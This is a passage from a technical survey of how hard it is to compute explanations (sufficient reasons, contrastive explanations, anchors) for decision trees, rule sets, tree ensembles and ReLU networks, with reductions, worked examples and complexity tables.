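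The next step is to build a small decision tree for this classifier. The tree starts as a path that tests a, b, c and d in turn and follows the values in 1100. The path ends in a leaf of class 1, and every branch off it ends in a leaf of class 0. The other inputs are then added one at a time, each replacing the class 0 leaf it reaches with tests of the elements not yet tested on its path. Adding 1110 takes one test, 0111 takes three and 0011 takes two, so the finished tree has 10 tests and 11 leaves. In general, m sets over n elements give a tree with at most 2mn + 1 nodes, so the construction takes polynomial time.

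A set S of features is a sufficient reason for 0000 exactly when no input of class 1 has zeros on all of S. The ones in each of those inputs mark one of the sets, so this means that S shares an element with each set. No single feature is enough, because 0011 remains possible when a or b is fixed at 0, and 1100 when c or d is. The pairs give the following results:

| Features fixed at 0 | Inputs of class 1 still possible | Sufficient reason? | Dominating set? |
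|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0011 | no | no, d has no chosen neighbour |
| a, c | none | yes | yes |
| a, d | none | yes | yes |
| b, c | none | yes | yes |
| b, d | none | yes | yes |
| c, d | 1100 | no | no, a has no chosen neighbour |

For any k, a graph has a dominating set of at most k vertices exactly when the input has a sufficient reason of at most k features. Because the parameter stays the same, an FPT algorithm for explaining decision trees would give one for dominating set. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that this hardness also follows from a reduction by Barceló and colleagues that starts from directed graphs.

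### What a model class needs for this reduction

The reduction uses only one property of decision trees, which is that a small tree can recognise a given list of inputs. Ordyniak and colleagues turn this into a general method for proving hardness, based on two properties that a class of models may have. Both concern a family of sets of features:

- A class is *set-modelling* if, for any such family and either class label c, we can build in polynomial time a model that outputs c exactly when the features equal to 1 form one of the sets.
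- A class is *subset-modelling* if we can do the same with a model that outputs c exactly when the features equal to 1 include all of some set in the family.

Decision trees are set-modelling. Decision sets and decision lists are subset-modelling, because each set in the family becomes one rule that requires all the features in that set to be 1. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is therefore W[2]-hard for all three models, by the argument above.

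Subset-modelling also makes contrastive explanations hard. If we turn the four sets from the example into four rules, such as "if a = 1 and b = 1 then 1", and explain the input 1111 instead of 0000, every rule applies and the class is 1. To reach class 0, we must set at least one feature of each rule to 0, so the smallest set of features to flip is again a smallest hitting set. Flipping b and c gives 1001, which satisfies no rule. Because the contrastive explanation has the same size as the hitting set, finding one of at most k features for a decision set or decision list is W[2]-hard. The flip search is therefore close to the best kind of algorithm to expect for these models, even though their rules are easy to read. Ordyniak and colleagues had proved only W[1]-hardness for this problem in the 2024 version of their work.

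The contrastive problem is in P for decision trees, although decision sets look simpler. The difference arises because a tree may need far more space to express the same classifier. Suppose a decision set has m rules, each requiring two features of its own to be 1. The 2^m inputs in which exactly one feature of each pair is 0 are all in class 0. A tree must find a 0 in every pair before it reaches a leaf of class 0, and those zeros identify one of the 2^m inputs, so no two of these inputs can share a leaf. With 20 rules, the tree has more than a million leaves. The algorithm for trees runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree, which can be exponential in the number of rules.

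For ensembles of trees, the homogeneous model problem again does most of the work. Ordyniak and colleagues encode clique as a vote among tiny trees. Take a graph with four vertices u, v, w and x and every edge except the one between u and v, and ask whether it has a clique of three vertices. The ensemble has 13 trees, so class 1 needs seven votes:

- Four identical trees vote 0 if u and v are both 1, and otherwise vote 1.
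- Four trees, one per vertex, vote 1 if that vertex's feature is 1.
- Five trees always vote 0.

The all-zero input gets four votes for class 1, so it is in class 0. Setting u, w and x to 1 gives 4 + 3 = 7 votes and reverses the decision. Setting only u and w to 1 gives six votes, and setting all four features to 1 gives four votes, because the first group of trees then votes 0. In general, the construction needs a graph whose vertices are coloured with k colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, which limits its cliques to k vertices. Clique is still W[1]-hard on such graphs.

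This ensemble is constant exactly when the graph has no clique of size k. Deciding whether the empty set is a sufficient reason is therefore coNP-hard, even when each tree has at most five nodes. The same construction shows that finding a contrastive explanation of at most k features is W[1]-hard, because a clique of size k is a smallest set of features that reverses the all-zero input's decision.

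The table shows how hard it is to find a smallest explanation when k is the parameter. The problem is W[2]-hard for neural networks because they can simulate decision sets.

| Model | Contrastive explanation | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | P | in XP, W[2]-hard |
| Decision set or list | in XP, W[2]-hard | para-coNP-hard |
| Ensemble of decision trees | in XP, W[1]-hard | para-coNP-hard |
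| Neural network | in XP, W[2]-hard | para-coNP-hard |

### Global explanations of decision trees

The reduction from hitting set does not work for global explanations of decision trees, because a global explanation can fix features to any values. In the example with four vertices, setting a = 1 and d = 1 forces class 0, since no input of class 1 has both. Two such features also force class 0 in any graph with two vertices that are not adjacent and share no neighbour, so a global explanation can have two features even if every dominating set is large.

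Ordyniak and colleagues use a larger tree instead and prove W[1]-hardness by a reduction from clique. The top of the tree tests extra features unrelated to the graph, and below it are 2^k copies of a part that encodes the graph, each with its own extra features. A global explanation with k features cannot cut off all the copies by fixing extra features, so it must select vertices that form a clique.

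The reduction builds a decision tree whose size is proportional to k²·2^k times the square of the number of vertices. This is too large for a polynomial-time reduction, because k can grow with the graph, but a parameterized reduction allows it. By contrast, the reduction from clique to vertex cover takes polynomial time but changes the parameter too much to be a parameterized reduction. The hardness result for decision trees therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for finding smallest global explanations unless FPT = W[1], but it is not known whether the problem is NP-hard. Ordyniak and colleagues remark that this is rare among natural problems.

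### Is k the natural parameter?

The case for using k as the parameter rests on the assumption that useful explanations are short. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) describes this as a typical assumption about contrastive explanations and gives it as the reason for studying the smallest ones. Even if people do find short explanations more useful, a given decision may not have one.

A decision with a small sufficient reason may have no small contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so a small k for one does not imply a small k for the other. If a classifier outputs 1 only when all n features are 1, any single feature is a sufficient reason for its decision on the all-zero input, but the only contrastive explanation is the set of all n features. If a classifier outputs 1 when an odd number of features are 1, any single feature is a contrastive explanation for every decision, because changing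 it reverses the output, but the only sufficient reason is the full set.

For contrastive explanations, the argument for using k as the parameter is fairly strong. A person who will act on at most three changes can fix k = 3 in advance. The search then either finds a set of changes that reverses the decision or proves that the decision is robust to any change of up to three features. This is practical on an ordinary computer with up to about 1,000 binary features and a fast model.

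The argument is much weaker for sufficient reasons. A short reason is quick to read, but it must hold for every input that shares those few values, and the shorter it is, the more inputs there are to check. If a bank tells an applicant that income and debts alone decided the outcome, it is claiming that no combination of other answers on the form would have changed it. So a small k helps only if the model makes checking easy, as a decision tree does, or if some other quantity is also small, such as the number of rules. For neural networks, the depth also matters.

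The hardness results also do not settle how much an algorithm could improve on n^k. If FPT ≠ W[1], W[1]-hardness implies that the exponent has to grow with k, but a running time such as n^√k would still be possible, which for k = 9 is n³ instead of n⁹. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) used to rule out such running times for clique. Now that ETH has been refuted, Molter reports that Szeider recovers the same bound from a new assumption, the *k × k Clique Hypothesis*. It concerns the problem of picking one vertex from each row of a graph whose vertices form a k × k grid, so that all the chosen vertices are adjacent to each other. Trying every choice takes k^k steps, or 2^O(k log k), and the hypothesis is that no algorithm achieves 2^o(k log k). The satisfiability algorithms that refuted ETH are not known to achieve this running time in general.

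If the hypothesis is true, the bound also applies to contrastive explanations for tree ensembles, because the voting construction keeps k the same and produces an ensemble of polynomial size. No algorithm could then find these explanations in time f(k)·N^o(k), where N is the size of the ensemble, so the exponent would have to grow in proportion to k.

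## The number of input features as the parameter

Limiting n, the total number of features, makes sufficient reasons easier to check, while limiting only the explanation size k does not. When the features are binary, every explanation problem described so far is in FPT with n as the parameter, for any model that runs in polynomial time. These models include neural networks and tree ensembles, for which finding a smallest sufficient reason is para-coNP-hard with k as the parameter.

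### Running the model on every input

The algorithm is exhaustive search with some bookkeeping:

1. Run the model on all 2^n inputs and store the classes.
2. For each input whose class differs from that of the input to explain, mark the set of features on which the two inputs differ. Flipping exactly these features changes the class.
3. Take the features one at a time. For each feature i and each set that contains i, mark the set if the same set without i is marked. At the end, a set is marked exactly when it contains one of the flip sets from step 2.
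4. Call a set S a sufficient reason exactly when the set of all features outside S is unmarked.

The marked sets are the contrastive explanations, and step 4 follows from their duality with sufficient reasons. Step 3 takes n·2^(n−1) operations, and picking out the subset-minimal explanations takes about as many, for a total of about n·2^n.

For the decision list and the input e (x = 0, y = 0, z = 1), the inputs in the other class are 000, 010, 011 and 100. Step 2 therefore marks {z}, {y, z}, {y} and {x, z}, and step 3 adds {x, y} and {x, y, z}. Only the empty set and {x} stay unmarked, so the sufficient reasons are their complements, {x, y, z} and {y, z}.

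| Binary features | Model runs | Further steps (n·2^n) | Time for the runs | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 million | 21 million | 1 second | 131 kB |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 32 billion | 18 minutes | 134 MB |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 44 trillion | 13 days | 137 GB |

The times assume a million model runs per second, and the memory figures assume one bit per set. We can reuse the model runs for every input, so explaining each further decision takes only the n·2^n steps. Because each feature can be 0, 1 or free, global explanations need a larger table with 3^n entries, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 features. A partial assignment with a free feature forces a class exactly when setting that feature to 0 and setting it to 1 both force that class, so we can compute its entry from two others.

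The deletion algorithm needs far fewer runs to find just one subset-minimal explanation. When it tests a feature, the only new inputs are those with that feature flipped. If the explanation has s features, the algorithm needs at most (s + 1)·2^(n−s) runs. With 40 features and an explanation of 20, that is about 22 million runs, or 22 seconds. With an explanation of five features, it can take 206 billion runs, or more than two days.

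When the features are pixels or tokens, the problem is still in FPT, but the exponential factor is far too large to be practical. A black-and-white digit image with 784 pixels is one of about 10^236 possible images. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. Even if each token can only be kept or deleted, 100 tokens give about 1.3 × 10^30 versions.

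### Features with many values

If each feature has d possible values, the model has d^n inputs. The table in steps 2 to 4 still has only 2^n entries, because it records which features differ, not how. Twenty features with ten values each would need 10^20 runs, or about three million years at the same speed.

The algorithm is therefore FPT in n and d together, but not in n alone. If the input lists the possible values, d^n is at most N^n, where N is the length of the input, so the problem is in XP. In general we cannot expect an FPT algorithm in n alone. Consider a classifier whose n features each name a vertex of a graph, and which outputs 1 if the n vertices form a clique. An input that names the same vertex every time is in class 0. The empty set is a sufficient reason for this classification exactly when the graph has no clique of n vertices, so an FPT algorithm for checking sufficient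 reasons would also give one for clique, parameterized by clique size.

Additive models avoid this growth because an algorithm can find each feature's worst case separately with d evaluations, or nd in all. *Additive Models Explained* proves that finding smallest sufficient reasons and smallest contrastive explanations takes polynomial time when each feature has a constant number of values, whether the components are neural networks, tree ensembles or splines (curves made of polynomial pieces). When the values are real numbers, or whole numbers from a range whose limits are written in binary, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-hard for neural network and tree ensemble components but still takes polynomial time for splines.

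The paper describes this dependence on the type of values as unique to additive models, in contrast to models such as neural networks. That is true when n can grow, because explaining a neural network is already hard with binary features. When n is fixed, the complexity of explaining a neural network also depends on the type of values.

### One real number can encode a formula

A real-valued feature can take infinitely many values, so no algorithm can list all the inputs. Other methods might still have worked when there are very few features, but *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, January 2026) rules them out for networks of unlimited depth. It proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with one real input and one output gives a non-zero output for some input. A ReLU neuron outputs its total, or 0 if the total is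 negative.

The proof uses the binary digits of the input as truth values for a 3-SAT formula. With three variables, the number 5/8 is 0.101 in binary, so it makes the first and third variables true and the second false. The network reads off the digits one by one. Two neurons can clip any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the network uses this as follows:

- It clips 4(2 · 5/8 − 1) + 1 = 2, which gives 1, the first digit. Doubling 5/8 and subtracting that digit leaves 1/4, or 0.01 in binary.
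- It clips 2(2 · 1/4 − 1) + 1 = 0, which gives 0, the second digit. Doubling 1/4 and subtracting 0 leaves 1/2.
- It clips (2 · 1/2 − 1) + 1 = 1, which gives 1, the third digit.

The rest of the network evaluates the formula. The value of a clause is the maximum of its three conditions, where a negated variable with value t counts as 1 − t. The value v of the formula is the minimum over its clauses. On inputs that are multiples of 1/8, v is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise.

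Between these multiples, the network can produce fractions instead of digits, so v could be positive even for an unsatisfiable formula. But if v is above 1/2, each clause has a condition above 1/2, and rounding every variable to 0 or 1 makes all those conditions true. Therefore, v never exceeds 1/2 for an unsatisfiable formula. The last neuron outputs max(0, 2v − 1), which is always 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and reaches 1 if it is satisfiable.

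Let a classifier output 1 when the network's output is at least 1/2, and consider the input 0, which makes every variable false. If that assignment satisfies the formula, we are done. Otherwise the input is in class 0, and the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking a sufficient reason is therefore coNP-hard for a network with a single real feature, and para-coNP-hard when parameterized by the number of features n. Deciding whether any change to that feature reverses the decision is NP-hard, because such a change exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In the reductions that Barceló and colleagues used for neural networks, the number of binary features grows with the instance, so those proofs did not rule out an efficient algorithm for few features.

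Numbers in a computer have finite precision, so a program can in principle try every possible input, but this is practical only with very few features. A 32-bit feature has about 4.3 billion possible values, which take 72 minutes to try at a million classifier runs per second. Two such features have 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, which would take more than 500,000 years at the same rate.

Networks with one input occur in practice as the components of neural additive models. To sort the features, Bassan and colleagues need to know how far each component can push the output towards the other class, but they consider computing this exactly to be usually infeasible. Instead, they use a verifier to narrow an interval around each component's worst case until the intervals of different features no longer overlap, which is enough to order the features. They also show that looking at the component curves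 is not enough. In a model trained on the FICO HELOC credit data, a user might conclude from the curves that feature 1 alone determines a positive decision, although small changes to feature 15 or 18 can reverse it.

### Real features and a fixed number of layers

The network in that proof needs more layers as the number of variables in the formula grows. If the number of layers is fixed, a small number of real features makes the problem easier, because the network is made of finitely many linear pieces.

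Suppose a network has one hidden layer with m neurons. Each neuron switches on or off along a hyperplane, which for two features is a line, and the m hyperplanes cut the input space into regions. Within a region, the output is a linear function of the features, and a linear program can find its maximum and minimum quickly. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, and in n dimensions the number grows roughly like m^n. For 100 neurons, the maximum is as follows:

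| Real features | Regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 5 | 79 million |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10^13 |

If we solve a thousand linear programs per second, five features take about 22 hours and ten take about 600 years. With ten binary features, we would only need to run the same network 1,024 times.

In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) extend the method to deeper networks by cutting every region again at each layer. With ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and at most m neurons in each hidden layer, this takes time m^((ℓ−1)n), up to a polynomial factor. They use the method for *verification*, which means deciding whether all inputs that satisfy some linear constraints lead to outputs that satisfy others. Fixing the features in S imposes linear constraints, so the method can also check whether S is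 a sufficient reason. Trying all 2^n sets S then finds a smallest sufficient reason, so this problem is in XP with n as the parameter when the number of layers is fixed.

Whether the problem is in FPT was posed as an open question at a learning theory conference in 2025. Froese and colleagues answered it for the basic verification task of deciding whether a network ever outputs a positive number. They proved that this task is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with only one hidden layer, and hard for higher levels of the W hierarchy with more layers.

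Their reduction starts from a graph whose vertices have k colours and asks for a clique with one vertex of each colour. The network has one real input per colour. Each vertex gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. Consider four vertices numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, joined by every edge except the one between 1 and 2. Vertices 1 and 2 are red, 4 is green and 8 is blue. The network adds up two kinds of narrow spikes, each of height 1:

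- For each colour, there is a spike wherever the input for that colour equals the number of one of its vertices.
- For each pair of colours, there is a spike wherever the two inputs add up to the sum for an edge. The sums here are 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12.

The inputs 1, 4 and 8 give three spikes of the first kind, and three of the second because the sums 1 + 4 = 5, 1 + 8 = 9 and 4 + 8 = 12 all belong to edges. In general, the total can reach k + k(k−1)/2 exactly when the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, and otherwise it is at least 1 lower. Three neurons are enough for a spike, so this network has 27 hidden neurons.

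If a classifier outputs 1 only when the total is within 1/2 of the maximum, the all-zero input is in class 0. The empty set is a sufficient reason for it exactly when there is no such clique. With real features and one hidden layer, even checking the empty set is therefore not in FPT unless FPT = W[1]. Each neuron has only a few non-zero weights, none of them very large, so the problem would still be hard if the number and size of these weights were restricted.

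Froese and colleagues place the one-hidden-layer problem in W[P], which contains every level of the W hierarchy and lies inside XP, but they do not know whether it belongs to any of those levels. In September 2026, they also concluded that listing the regions is essentially optimal, because ETH ruled out an exponent that grows more slowly than n. That argument fails now that ETH has been refuted, but the bound would still follow from the k × k Clique Hypothesis because the number of inputs equals the clique size.

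The regions also allow explanations that describe the whole region around the input with linear inequalities. According to *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), the inequalities that explain why a network made a decision are feasible to compute even in the worst case, but explaining why it did not make a different decision can take time exponential in n. Each inequality can involve every feature, so these explanations also become harder to read as n grows.

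Some questions about real-valued inputs are FPT in n alone. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives an algorithm that decides whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output, in time (n+1)^n up to a polynomial factor. Its search is at most n steps deep and considers at most n + 1 neurons at each step. But the paper also proves that verification stays coNP-hard for one hidden layer when n can grow, even if the inputs may vary only within a small region. Requiring an explanation to hold only near the original input therefore does not remove the worst-case hardness.

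### Grouping features

When n is too large, we can treat groups of features as single features, such as patches of an image or sentences of a text. For example, a digit image of 28 × 28 pixels has 16 patches of 7 × 7 pixels, so there are only 65,536 sets of patches.

In the strict version, an explanation is a set of patches whose pixels guarantee the class, whatever the other patches contain. This is still a sufficient reason in the original sense. Grouping pixels into patches reduces the number of candidate explanations, but each check must still cover every possible content of the other patches. For a neural network, this can take up to 65,536 calls to a verifier, each of which may be slow.

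The version that needs less computation gives each group a switch. When the switch is off, the group is replaced with something fixed, such as a grey patch, or simply deleted if it is a sentence. The result is a new classifier with one binary feature per group, so the exhaustive algorithm applies. The algorithm needs 65,536 model runs for the 16 patches and 4,096 for a text of 12 sentences.

The guarantee is weaker, however, because the explanation covers only the replacements that were tried. In the running example, if each feature is its own group and the replacement value is 0, switching off x and y changes nothing because both are already 0 in e, so {z} appears to explain the decision. But {z} is not a sufficient reason, because setting y to 1 puts the input in class 1. Replacing a feature with 1 instead would have revealed this.

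Both versions also give coarser explanations. If three pixels in three different patches force the class, the strict version can return all three patches, which contain 147 pixels. The number of groups stays small, since a sufficient reason with k features has features in at most k groups.

In the strict version, we can then refine the result by splitting only the patches in the explanation, because we already know the others are unnecessary. Cutting the three patches into rows of seven pixels gives 21 groups, which form about two million sets. This can discard many of the 147 pixels, but the result may not be the smallest explanation of the whole image, because that explanation could use pixels from the discarded patches.

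## Explanations checked only against recorded examples

A model with many features has too many possible inputs to run it on all of them, and sometimes only the company that owns the model can run it. An auditor may have only a table of past loan applications and the decision on each. The auditor can then check an explanation against those rows instead of all possible inputs. This makes checking fast for every kind of model, but an explanation that passes may fail on an input that isn't in the table.

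### Anchors and coverage

*The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* (Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider, 2023) gave the first complexity analysis of this problem. For an input x in the table, an *anchor* is a set A of features such that no row of another class agrees with x on every feature in A. The *coverage* of A is the number of other rows in x's class that agree with x on every feature in A. For example, {income, age} is an anchor for a declined applicant if no accepted applicant in the table had the same income and age. Its coverage is the number of other declined applicants with the same income and age.

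Coverage matters because an anchor can be correct but useless if only the input being explained meets its conditions. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) points out that it is trivial to choose conditions that specific. The *Minimum Anchor* problem therefore asks whether x has an anchor with at most k features and coverage at least c. The name comes from Anchors, a widely used program that samples inputs and looks for rules that hold with high probability. *Minimum Anchor* uses a stricter definition, which allows no exceptions in the table.

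Ordyniak and colleagues illustrate the problem with a table of six features and three classes:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Class | Features that differ from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | |
| r1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 4, 5, 6 |
| r2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| r3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 4, 6 |
| r4 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2, 4, 5, 6 |
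| r5 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 4, 5, 6 |
| r6 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3, 5, 6 |
| r7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1, 3, 4, 6 |

An anchor must exclude r5, r6 and r7, so it needs a feature from each of the sets {1, 4, 5, 6}, {3, 5, 6} and {1, 3, 4, 6}, which makes it a hitting set for them. The smallest anchor is {6}, but it covers only r2. The anchor {1, 3} has one more feature and covers all four of the other rows in class 1.

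Only the last column matters here. We can replace each value by 0 if it equals x's value and by 1 otherwise, and merge all classes other than x's into one. Features with many values therefore cause no extra difficulty, unlike in exhaustive search.

Conversely, any hitting-set instance can be turned into a table. Its rows are the inputs from the hardness proof for decision trees, but we don't need a tree that recognises them. The anchors for the all-zero row are exactly the hitting sets, so Minimum Anchor is NP-hard, and W[2]-hard with k as the parameter, even when c = 0.

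### What becomes easier

A program can check an anchor on a table of m rows and n features in at most mn steps by comparing x with each row. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, contrast this with checking a sufficient reason over all inputs, which is coNP-complete in general. For this reason, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a sample of inputs when a model is too complex to analyse directly.

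Each set of features can be checked quickly, so trying every set of at most k features solves Minimum Anchor in time proportional to n^k·m·k. The problem is therefore in XP for any model, including neural networks, whereas finding a smallest true sufficient reason for a neural network is para-coNP-hard in k.

The deletion algorithm also works on a table, where it finds a subset-minimal anchor in polynomial time, but the anchor may again be longer than necessary. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a nine-row example in which an existing polynomial-time method returns four features where three are enough. The paper's own heuristic prioritizes features that exclude many rows of other classes. Across 35 datasets, its anchors had 2.48 features on average, compared with an optimum of 2.36.

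### Which parameters make the smallest anchor easy to find

Besides k and c, Ordyniak and colleagues study three parameters that describe the table. The *maximum difference*, δ, is the largest number of features on which a row of another class differs from x. It is 4 in the example. The other two parameters measure the structure of the *incidence graph*, which has a vertex for every row and every feature, and an edge wherever a row differs from x on a feature:

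- *Rank-width* is small when we can split the graph in two repeatedly, down to single vertices, so that across each split the vertices on one side have only a few different patterns of neighbours on the other.
- *Twin-width* is small when we can merge the vertices two at a time until one is left, so that at every stage each merged group is partly joined to only a few other groups, meaning that some but not all of the possible edges between them exist.

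Tables with small rank-width also have small twin-width, but not the other way round. For example, planar graphs, which we can draw without crossing edges, have bounded twin-width but can have arbitrarily large rank-width.

The five parameters have 32 combinations, and Ordyniak and colleagues classify them all:

| Quantities that stay small | Complexity of Minimum Anchor |
|---|---|
| Rank-width, with or without others | FPT |
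| k and δ | FPT |
| k and twin-width | FPT, if the order of merging is part of the input |
| k, with or without c | in XP, W[2]-hard |
| Any of c, δ and twin-width, without k or rank-width | para-NP-hard |

Requiring an explanation to cover at least c rows, or at least a given fraction of the rows in x's class, does not make any combination of parameters harder or easier.

The algorithm for small k and δ resembles the one for vertex cover. It picks a row of another class that the current set does not exclude and tries each of the at most δ features on which that row differs from x. After k choices it has explored at most δ^k branches. In the example with k = 2, it might start with r6 and branch on features 3, 5 and 6. Feature 6 alone excludes all three rows. If it chooses feature 3, r5 remains, and adding feature 1 excludes it, which gives {1, 3}.

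The algorithm finds every subset-minimal anchor with at most k features and counts the coverage of each. It can ignore other anchors because adding a feature never increases coverage. With 1,000 features, k = 4 and δ = 5, the search has at most 625 branches, compared with about 41 billion sets of four features.

A small δ does not make the problem tractable without a small k. If every row of another class differs from x on exactly two features, we can treat the features as vertices and the rows as edges, so that an anchor is a vertex cover. Vertex cover is NP-hard even on planar graphs. The incidence graph of a planar graph is also planar, since it only adds a vertex in the middle of each edge. Planar graphs have bounded twin-width, so the problem is NP-hard even when δ = 2, c = 0 and twin-width is below a fixed constant.

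In earlier work, Ordyniak and Szeider found that the maximum difference between rows tends to be small in real data. They took the maximum over all pairs of rows, while δ compares x only with rows of other classes, so δ can be smaller still. However, δ will not be small for a table of unrounded measurements, where two rows seldom share a value. Grouping the values into a few ranges reduces δ, but it can also make two rows of different classes identical, and then neither has an anchor.

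Small rank-width is the only one of these conditions that makes the problem tractable by itself. The algorithm uses a way of building the incidence graph from single vertices, each with one of ω labels, where ω is small whenever rank-width is. Each step either relabels vertices or joins two parts by adding all edges between certain labels. Vertices of one part that share a label get the same new edges from then on, so the algorithm can forget which of them it chose. For each part, it records only:

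- the labels that contain a chosen feature;
- the labels that contain a row of another class still to exclude;
- the labels that contain a row counted towards coverage;
- the number of rows counted so far, and the smallest number of chosen features that achieves all this.

The first three items have at most 2^(3ω) combinations. When ω = 3, that is at most 512 combinations for each possible coverage count, regardless of the table's size. Neither k nor c has to be small. The algorithm returns a smallest anchor with the required coverage.

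### Where an anchor can fail

Suppose a table records five of the eight inputs of the decision list from the first section. Written in the order x, y, z, they are 001, 101 and 110 in class 0, and 010 and 011 in class 1. The input to explain is e = 001. Both class 1 rows differ from e on y, so {y} is an anchor, and it covers 101. But {y} is not a sufficient reason, because the unrecorded input 000 also has y = 0 and is in class 1.

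Anchors for different classes can also contradict each other. For the row 010, {x, z} is an anchor because no recorded input of class 0 has both x = 0 and z = 0. The input 000 then fits an explanation for class 0 (y = 0) and an explanation for class 1 (x = 0 and z = 0). Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) proved in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* that no method can avoid such contradictions while always returning an explanation and leaving out every feature that the table shows to be unnecessary.

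An anchor is safe if no possible new row can contradict it. Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026) proved in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* that an anchor is safe only if the table already contains every input that matches it. In the example, {y, z} is safe because its two matching inputs, 001 and 101, are both recorded in class 0. Finding the smallest safe anchor takes polynomial time, but short anchors are safe only in very large tables. With 30 binary features, an anchor of five features matches 2^25 inputs, so the table would need about 34 million rows to make that one anchor safe.

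A smaller table still gives some reliable information. Every sufficient reason is also an anchor, so the smallest sufficient reason is at least as large as the smallest anchor. Contrastive explanations from a table are always correct, because each comes from an input whose class is recorded. However, the table can miss some of them. The five rows show that changing y reverses the decision on e, but they don't show that changing z also does.

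If the rows are a random sample, statistics can limit the error on average. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, look for the rule with at most k conditions that best imitates the model on the sample. With probability at least 1 − p, this rule's average error over all inputs is at most ε above that of the best such rule, provided the sample has at least (2/ε²)(k ln n + ln(2/p)) rows, where n is the number of features. For 60 features, k = 5, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.05, that is about 4,800 rows, and a hundred times as many features would roughly double it.

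The guarantee is an average over inputs, so a particular explanation can be much worse. Even the best short rule may be poor. Koriche and colleagues tested explanations of five features for neural networks on 25 datasets. The average error was below 20% on 20 of them but reached 66% on a tumour dataset.

Another argument for not checking every input is that some inputs cannot occur. Cooper and Amgoud's example is a record that describes a pregnant man. A sufficient reason that must also hold for impossible inputs can be longer than necessary, so they define explanations over only inputs that satisfy known constraints. A table leaves out impossible inputs automatically, but it also leaves out rare ones and gives no way to distinguish the two.

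### A digit classifier on 510 inputs and on all of them

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) used a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits to measure the difference between checking explanations against a table of recorded examples and checking them against every possible input. The tree reads each image as 16 blocks with four possible brightness values each, which gives 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. It has 121 leaves and classifies 76.7% of the held-out images correctly. Simas asked how many blocks are needed to determine the tree's prediction, right or wrong, for every input.

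A single set of blocks that works for all inputs must separate every pair of rows with different predictions, whereas an anchor, which explains one decision, only has to separate x from the rows of other classes. Finding a set for all inputs is still a hitting-set problem. The 510 distinct held-out inputs gave 21,203 different sets of distinguishing blocks, and Simas discarded those implied by smaller ones, which left 19. A search through all 2^16 sets of blocks found that 11 blocks are enough, and that five sets of 11 work.

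Over all 4.3 billion inputs, 15 blocks are necessary, all except block 13. Simas could determine this by comparing pairs of leaves instead of running the tree on each input. Every leaf accepts a range of values for each block, and a block is necessary exactly when two leaves with different predictions have overlapping ranges on all the other blocks. With 121 leaves, there are at most 7,260 pairs to compare. The 11 blocks that Simas had selected using the held-out inputs leave out four of these 15. For each of the four, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in that block and receive different predictions.

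Explaining a single prediction needs at most ten blocks, not 15, because the tree is ten levels deep and fixing the blocks on an input's path forces its class. The number 15 may also be higher than necessary for real handwriting, because some of the 4.3 billion inputs are implausible as images of digits. If the kept blocks only have to work for the held-out inputs and every other plausible image, the smallest number lies between 11 and 15, and finding it would require a definition of a plausible image.

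## Decision trees, rule sets and rule lists

Simas answered a question about 4.3 billion inputs by comparing the 121 leaves of a tree. The same idea works for other models with a simple structure. An algorithm examines the parts of the model instead of its inputs, so it can handle many features. For a decision tree, the quantity that should be small is the number of leaves of the *rarer class*, the class that has fewer leaves. For decision sets and decision lists, it is the number of rules or the number of conditions in the longest rule.

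Ordyniak and colleagues worked out which of these quantities make smallest explanations easy to find:

| Model | What stays small | Smallest contrastive explanation | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | nothing | P | NP-hard |
| Decision tree | leaves of the rarer class | P | FPT |
| Decision set or list | nothing | NP-hard | NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Decision set or list | number of rules | FPT | FPT |
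| Decision set or list | longest rule | para-NP-hard | para-coNP-hard |
| Decision set or list | longest rule and explanation size k | FPT | para-coNP-hard |

Finding global explanations is also fixed-parameter tractable when parameterized by the number of leaves of the rarer class or the number of rules in the model. Subset-minimal explanations of every kind can be found in polynomial time for decision trees, but finding even a subset-minimal sufficient reason is coNP-hard for decision sets and lists.

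Most of the FPT entries follow from one theorem about logical circuits. To apply it, we translate the model into a circuit and write the definition of an explanation as a formula.

### From a tree to a circuit

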